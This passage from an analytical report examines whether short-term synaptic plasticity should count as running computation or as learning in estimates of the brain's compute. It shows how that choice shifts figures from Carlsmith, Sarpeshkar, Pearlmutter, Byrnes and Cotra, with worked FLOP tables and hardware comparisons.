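The MIT and Constantinidis laboratories may disagree partly because they used different tasks, and each could be right about the tasks it studied. A monkey that has to look at a remembered location knows during the delay which movement it will make, and Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that some of the firing reflects the monkey holding that movement back. A monkey that has to recognise an object doesn't yet know where it will look. Mozumder and colleagues agree that their results might not extend to memory for objects.

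### Measuring a synapse during a delay

None of these experiments measured the strength of a synapse. Electrodes in the brain detect spikes, and EEG detects the summed voltages of many neurons. As Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) note in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, the imaging methods of cognitive neuroscience measure only neural activity. Measuring a synapse's strength directly usually means recording the voltage or current inside the receiving neuron while making a known sending neuron fire, which is very hard in an animal performing a task.

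A flash or magnetic pulse tests the synapses more directly, because the response to it depends on the synapses it passes through. But the response also depends on how close each neuron already is to its firing threshold, how much inhibition it receives and whether it was already firing weakly. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, which uses the flash method, says the physiological mechanism by which the flash reveals a memory isn't yet clear.

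Recordings from single neurons in people have the same limitation. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe* reports neurons that stopped firing for a remembered item and later started again. While they were silent, the memory could have been held in synapses, inside the cells, or in the firing of some other part of the brain.

A more decisive experiment would block facilitation at chosen synapses during a delay while recording the firing of the neurons they connect. The results would distinguish between three possibilities.

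| What holds the memory | Firing during the delay, with facilitation blocked | Memory after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Firing that doesn't need facilitation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Firing that facilitated synapses support | Weakens or stops | Worse |
| Facilitated synapses, with little firing | Little change | Worse |

The block would have to start and stop within a fraction of a second, so that it didn't interfere with seeing the item or giving the answer. It would also have to not change the response to a single spike or the rate at which vesicles refill. Shin and colleagues abolished facilitation in chosen neurons by knocking down synaptotagmin 7, but the knockdown lasted for weeks and also slowed refilling. A good control would be to apply the same block in trials with no delay, where it should not impair performance if facilitation matters only for storage.

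The experiment would need at least two kinds of trial, one with an attended item and one with a postponed item, because facilitation might be necessary only for the postponed one. If memory survived blocking facilitation in both, augmentation or a fast Hebbian change might still be holding it, and each would need a separate test.

### What the running budget has to include

If firing alone holds everything in working memory, and facilitation contributes nothing to that firing, then most estimates of running computation could leave out short-term plasticity as far as memory is concerned. The remaining reasons to include it would be gain control, filtering and timing, which many tasks may not need.

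On a mixed account, firing holds whatever a person is attending to or working on, while synapses either hold what can wait or help the firing continue. This account fits the evidence better. It allows for persistent firing in spatial tasks and that firing's link to errors, and it explains the traces between trials and the effects of magnetic pulses. Barbosa and colleagues and Mozumder and colleagues give the strongest evidence for activity, but neither group rules out the mixed account.

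If working memory relies on both neural firing and synaptic change, then synaptic change plays a part in tasks that last only seconds. Someone who reads a phone number, answers a quick question and then dials has to remember the digits while attending to something else. Synapses may hold the digits for part of that time, so an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the brain should include short-term plasticity until someone shows that working memory survives without it. A machine built differently might do the same task with firing alone, as the fixed networks at MIT suggest.

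## How the choice of budget moves the estimates

Moving short-term plasticity from the learning budget to the running budget can make the running budget 36 times larger, or only about a third larger. The effect depends mainly on how many FLOPs the running budget already includes for each spike through a synapse, and published figures range from 1 to 100.

### Published allowances per spike

For synaptic transmission, Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. The low end comes from the simplest estimate, which counts a single addition per spike. The high end covers Rahul Sarpeshkar's more detailed model, which needs about 40 FLOPs, and leaves room for anything the simple model misses, such as complicated uses of randomness in transmitter release. Carlsmith allows the same range for learning. He thinks 1 to 10 FLOPs per spike would cover short-term and Hebbian plasticity, while 100 would also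 cover his highest figure for Benna and Fusi's chains of variables.

If 1e13 to 1e15 spikes pass through synapses each second, transmission and learning each take between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the same range for firing decisions, the calculations that determine when each neuron fires. His range for all three together is also 1e13 to 1e17, because he rounds to the nearest power of ten. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and unlikely (less than 10%) that more than 1e21 is needed. These ranges are so wide that moving short-term plasticity from one category to another does not visibly change the estimates.

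An allowance of 1 to 10 FLOPs looks low for short-term plasticity. If each synapse has its own u and x, updating them takes 35 FLOPs per spike, or 15 with precomputed tables. The computation fits easily within Carlsmith's lower range only if all the synapses on an axon share u and x, because each synapse then needs about one extra FLOP. His examples of learning models include Hebbian rules, at perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, but not the Tsodyks–Markram model.

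Sarpeshkar's 2010 budget, as Carlsmith reports it, allots 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse for multiplying by the weight, 40 for a filter and at least 10 for learning. Sarpeshkar assumed 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 spikes per second, which gives at least 6e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The filter represents how ion channels in the receiving neuron open and close over about 20 milliseconds after a spike, so it keeps a trace of recent input, but Sarpeshkar counts it separately from learning. His budget has no separate item for facilitation or depression.

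According to Open Philanthropy's notes of their conversation, Pearlmutter considered 100 FLOPs per spike, doubled for learning, fairly reasonable overall. The doubling comes from backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial networks, in which computing the corrections takes about as much arithmetic as computing the output. He thought 100 full-precision FLOPs was pessimistic for transmission alone, because much less demanding low-precision operations would probably be enough.

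| Budget | Transmission, FLOPs per spike | Learning, FLOPs per spike | Place of short-term plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | Learning |
| Sarpeshkar | 41 | At least 10 | No separate item |
| Pearlmutter | 100 | 100 | Transmission |

Carlsmith also tries to limit the learning budget by its energy use. On Lennie's figures, more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to standard signaling, so learning would add less than a factor of two if computation scaled with energy. But energy is a poor guide to the computation that short-term plasticity requires, because short-term depression uses no energy beyond the vesicle release and refilling that transmission needs anyway, and a program still has to calculate it.

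### A worked example

The figures in the next table are this report's own estimates. They assume 1e14 spikes through synapses per second (the middle of Carlsmith's range) and 35 FLOPs per spike for short-term plasticity. They leave out firing decisions and long-term learning.

| FLOPs per spike for transmission | Running figure if short-term plasticity is learning | Running figure if it is running computation | Increase |
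|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e14 FLOP/s | 3.6e15 FLOP/s | 36 times |
| 41 | 4.1e15 FLOP/s | 7.6e15 FLOP/s | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 1e16 FLOP/s | 1.35e16 FLOP/s | 1.35 times |

The total for the top row is 3.6e15 FLOP/s under either classification. With precomputed tables, the larger running figure in that row falls to 1.6e15. If the synapses on each axon share u and x, it falls to about 2e14, and the classification then changes the running figure by only a factor of two.

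Counting the compute for firing decisions further reduces the effect of including short-term plasticity. A neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich, which Carlsmith considers a decent default, takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or 1.3e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. Adding this to the top row gives 1.4e15 FLOP/s without short-term plasticity and 4.9e15 with it, which is 3.5 times as much. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic and more detailed description of a neuron's ion channels, takes about 1.2e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and short-term plasticity then adds only 3%. The classification therefore matters most to someone who thinks very simple neuron models are good enough but synapses need their own changing state.

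### Double counting and omission

The bottom row of the table may count short-term plasticity twice. Carlsmith's 100 FLOPs for transmission exceed Sarpeshkar's 41 by 59, which leaves room for the 35 FLOPs for short-term plasticity. If the 100 already include those 35, the running figure would be 1e16, with nothing added for short-term plasticity.

An estimate that combines budgets from different people can also easily count short-term plasticity twice. This may happen if it takes its transmission figure from Pearlmutter or Marblestone, who both considered recent spiking there, and its learning figure from Carlsmith. An estimate can instead omit short-term plasticity if it takes Carlsmith's 1 FLOP for transmission and applies Pearlmutter's doubling for learning. The resulting 2 FLOPs per spike don't cover a separate u and x at each synapse.

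Multiplication also makes the total depend on the classification; reclassifying short-term plasticity leaves the total unchanged only when the budget is a sum. Suppose transmission takes 1 FLOP per spike and short-term plasticity takes 35. If short-term plasticity counts as running computation, Pearlmutter's factor of 2 applies to both, and the total is 2 × (1 + 35) = 72 FLOPs per spike. If it counts as learning and is added separately, the factor applies only to transmission, and the total is 2 × 1 + 35 = 37.

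The right answer depends on how the brain learns. If learning requires tracing errors back through the changing values of u and x, as backpropagation through such a network would, then doubling all 36 is reasonable. A Hebbian rule that adjusts only the weight w would need far less.

### Counting spikes or time steps

All these figures count FLOPs for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updates u and x every millisecond needs about 6,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 6e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses and 6e18 for 1e15. Even the lower total is more than four times what the event-driven method needs with the highest spike rate in Carlsmith's range and 135 FLOPs per spike. The update method therefore affects the estimate more than whether short-term plasticity is counted as running computation or as learning.

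Carlsmith calls time steps at synapses the most salient route to a higher learning budget, because one-millisecond steps multiply the compute for a single update by 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. Various experts use such steps by default. Others combine time steps with event-driven updates. A 2009 cortical simulator that Carlsmith describes updated neurons at regular intervals but synapses only when something happened to them.

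The classification can affect the estimate indirectly, by changing the counting method. Carlsmith's event-driven assumption covers only synapses with constant weights, and under learning he also considers time steps. A reader who follows his headings might therefore use event-driven counting for transmission and time steps for short-term plasticity. Learning would then seem to need far more compute than the brain's running computation, although event-driven counting could work for both.

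### One FLOP or a thousand

Estimates can diverge widely, as a disagreement between two AI safety researchers shows. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for running an AI as capable as a human scientist. With 1e14 synapses, that is 1 FLOP per synapse per second. David Dalrymple (davidad) replied on X that it should be about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second.

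Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate and revises it downwards. He thinks 1e14 synapses is a better guess than 1e15, because many neurons have fewer connections than the large cells of the cortex, and he prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. That rate would give only 0.1 FLOPs per synapse per second, so his bound is somewhat higher than his preferred figures imply. He also thinks one FLOP per spike may be too high. In one model he cites, groups of synapses do little more than the logical operations AND and OR.

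More broadly, he distinguishes between doing a job and simulating the machine that does it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. In a 2025 addition, he cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. Less faithful programs had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

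Davidad's figure comes from a guess about the chemistry inside neurons. He imagines that each small compartment of a cell has about ten interacting variables, which change in important nonlinear ways about 100 times per second. At one operation per variable per update, that makes 1,000 operations per second for each compartment. He points to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a form of long-term plasticity that depends on the order and spacing of spikes and seems to have complicated dynamics on a scale of ten milliseconds. He also suggests that networks of molecules regulate synaptic weights and other adjustable properties of the cell.

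Davidad says his estimate would be much lower for inference alone. He argues that slow chemical processes can still matter for learning, though people often dismiss them because they can't affect the brain's immediate response to an input. His thousandfold disagreement with Byrnes is therefore mostly about learning and memory, and it doesn't imply that running the brain takes 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. His reasons also concern processes other than ordinary facilitation and depression.

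In a later note on his own post, Byrnes guesses that learning matters for fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses. He thinks that the cortex updates itself only where something surprising or confusing has happened, and that the vast majority of spikes serve inference. But the brain may be unable to predict which spikes will matter, so a program might have to update eligibility traces for many other spikes too.

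Byrnes's 1% figure can't apply to facilitation and depression, because they follow ordinary spikes whether or not anything surprising happens. Someone who put short-term plasticity under learning and then counted it for only 1% of spikes would reduce its estimate from 35 FLOPs per spike to an average of 0.35. Byrnes doesn't make this calculation, but anyone who combines his figure with Carlsmith's headings could easily make this mistake.

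Byrnes's games-console example is a better argument for leaving short-term plasticity out, since perhaps only a faithful copy of the brain needs it. The fixed-synapse networks at MIT did one working-memory task without it, which supports him on that task. But he doesn't justify the size of the reduction in compute he expects, about a factor of 100, and a program that replaces facilitation with something else still needs compute for the replacement.

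### Comparing a brain with a deployed model

A deployed AI model usually has fixed weights, so the natural comparison is with the estimate for the brain's running computation. Byrnes compares his bound with the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s. On the assumptions in the top row of the worked example, counting short-term plasticity in the running estimate raises the requirement from about one card to 43. With Byrnes's preferred 1e13 spikes per second, the requirement is just over four cards.

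The same change affects his comparison with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3e11 FLOPs. He then supposes that a tenth of the cortex does similar work during a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, which comes to 3e12 FLOPs if the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s. GPT-3 would then need a tenth as much arithmetic per thought, or 1/360 as much if each spike takes 36 FLOPs instead of 1. Only the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's synapses differs between the two comparisons, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the brain thinks less efficiently.

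A fair comparison must treat both systems alike. Engineers count a transformer's cache as part of inference, so leaving out the brain's short-lived synaptic state favours the brain. The comparison is biased towards the transformer if it includes every chemical detail of the synapse but counts only the transformer's useful arithmetic.

The estimates also depend on the hardware. According to one reply to Byrnes's post, graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense matrix multiplication, in which every unit connects to every other. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense version would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The reply's estimate for this version is 1e17 FLOP/s, assuming it processes 1e15 possible connections, most of them absent, 100 times per second. The multiplications by zero correspond to neither learning nor running computation in the brain.

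Moving data could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. The RTX 4090 can read about 1e12 bytes of memory per second. A model with 1e14 synapses would need to read 1e14 bytes per second, which would take about 100 cards, according to the same reply. If each number takes one byte and spikes arrive at 1e14 synapses per second, also reading and writing u and x would multiply the data moved by five and raise the total to about 500 cards. The 35 extra FLOPs might add hardly any time, since the processors would mostly be waiting for data.

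Byrnes answers the memory objection by arguing that the brain's knowledge would fit into far fewer bytes than the brain has synapses. His revised guess is at most about 100 gigabytes. He adds that short-term information should take little room, because a program could store it once for each of the roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex. This amounts to having all the synapses on an axon share one u and one x. At one byte each, the two variables would take 40 gigabytes, more than the card's 24. Giving each of 1e14 synapses its own u and x would take 200,000 gigabytes. The memory needed therefore depends much more on whether synapses can share their state than on which budget includes that state.

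Some estimates don't depend on whether short-term plasticity counts as computation or learning. Carlsmith's functional method takes the computation an existing machine uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes about 1e9 calculations per second, which he scaled up to 1e14 for the brain. If a program does the retina's job without short-term plasticity, the estimate already includes whatever the program does instead. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and partly because it is uncertain how much computation a full replacement would take.

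### A lifetime of computation

The computation a brain does over a lifetime includes both budgets. Cotra (2020) estimated this total in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* as part of a forecast of transformative AI, by which she meant AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, the roughly 32 years it takes a person to reach peak productivity, and got 1e24 FLOPs.

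If the per-second figure already includes everything, reclassifying short-term plasticity does not change the estimate. But multiplying a figure for running computation alone by 1e9 seconds and calling the result a lifetime total can mislead. In the worked example with 1 FLOP for transmission, the result is 1e23 FLOPs without short-term plasticity and 3.6e24 with it. With 100 FLOPs for transmission, the totals are 1e25 and 1.35e25. Updating every synapse each millisecond gives 6e26 to 6e27 FLOPs.

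The gap between 1e23 and 3.6e24 would have looked important in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 1e23 FLOPs in the largest training run of 2019. That was about as much computation as a person does in growing up if the estimate leaves out short-term plasticity, but less than 3% as much if the estimate includes it. Cotra doubted that a human lifetime was the right comparison. She thought such a short training run would be enough only if AI systems learned much more efficiently than they did then, and when she did use this comparison, her median requirement was about 1,000 times the lifetime figure.

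Davidad's disagreement with Byrnes also concerns a lifetime total. For 1e14 synapses over 3e8 seconds (almost ten years), 1 FLOP per synapse per second gives 3e22 FLOPs, and 1,000 gives 3e25. Davidad's larger figure includes learning, so it should be compared with the compute used to train a model rather than to run one.

Ratios between training and running computation also require a consistent budget. Byrnes observes that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. The ratio stays at 20 as long as training and running use the same figure per second. But 20 years at 3.6e15 FLOP/s, which includes short-term plasticity, is 720 times as much computation as one year at 1e14 FLOP/s, which excludes it. Nearly all of that increase comes from changing what the figure includes.

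### Cotra's forecasts from 2020

The brain's running figure had a larger effect on Cotra's main forecasts, which assumed that a transformative model would resemble the neural networks of the time. Her formula was

Training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOPs the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of horizons that training requires.

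In an example about learning new video games, Cotra set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. The model ran on 1e11 FLOPs per subjective second, had 3e9 parameters and needed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds). These values give about 2e25 FLOPs, matching her figure. Her written calculation has 1e11 in place of the number of parameters, which would give 4e26, so this appears to be an error in the text.

For the transformative model itself, Cotra assumed about 1e16 FLOPs per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and a number of parameters about a thirtieth of F. A larger F therefore raises the training estimate both because each second of training takes more compute and because a model with more parameters needs more data. With α at 0.8, training compute grows as F to the power 1.8, so a tenfold increase in F multiplies it by 63, which she rounds to about 100.

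Applied mechanically, the formula turns the 36-fold increase in the worked example into a 630-fold increase in training computation, and the 1.35-fold increase into a 1.7-fold one. But the factor of 630 is hard to justify, because short-term plasticity adds far more arithmetic than parameters. The state variables u and x don't count towards P. Even if every synapse had its own U, τF and τD as well as a weight, P would rise only fourfold. Training would then take about 110 times as much computation, or 36 times if P stayed the same.

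One of Cotra's alternatives, the genome hypothesis, sets the number of parameters near the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA, whatever the value of F. Under this hypothesis, a 36-fold increase in F would raise the training estimate exactly 36-fold.

These increases apply to Cotra's forecast only if her brain figure leaves out short-term plasticity. Her central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s matches Carlsmith's median for a model of the brain, and his budget includes learning. If her figure has the same scope, it already covers both short-term plasticity and long-term learning. F would then be too high, because it is supposed to include only the compute needed to run the model. If long-term learning had doubled F, removing it would reduce the training estimate by a factor of 3.5.

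Other uncertainties in the forecast were even larger. Cotra's median for this family of hypotheses ranged from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOPs, a factor of ten million, depending on the horizon.

The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* divides Cotra's framework into the questions of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods and when someone could afford it. The brain's FLOP/s bears on the first question, but later evidence has also changed the answer to the second. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later analysis by the forecaster Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, which reflects both better algorithms and more computing power. Crox used Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and newer projections of what AI companies plan to do. The inputs include companies' willingness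 to spend, the price of computation and the length of training runs, none of which depends on whether short-term plasticity counts as computation or learning.
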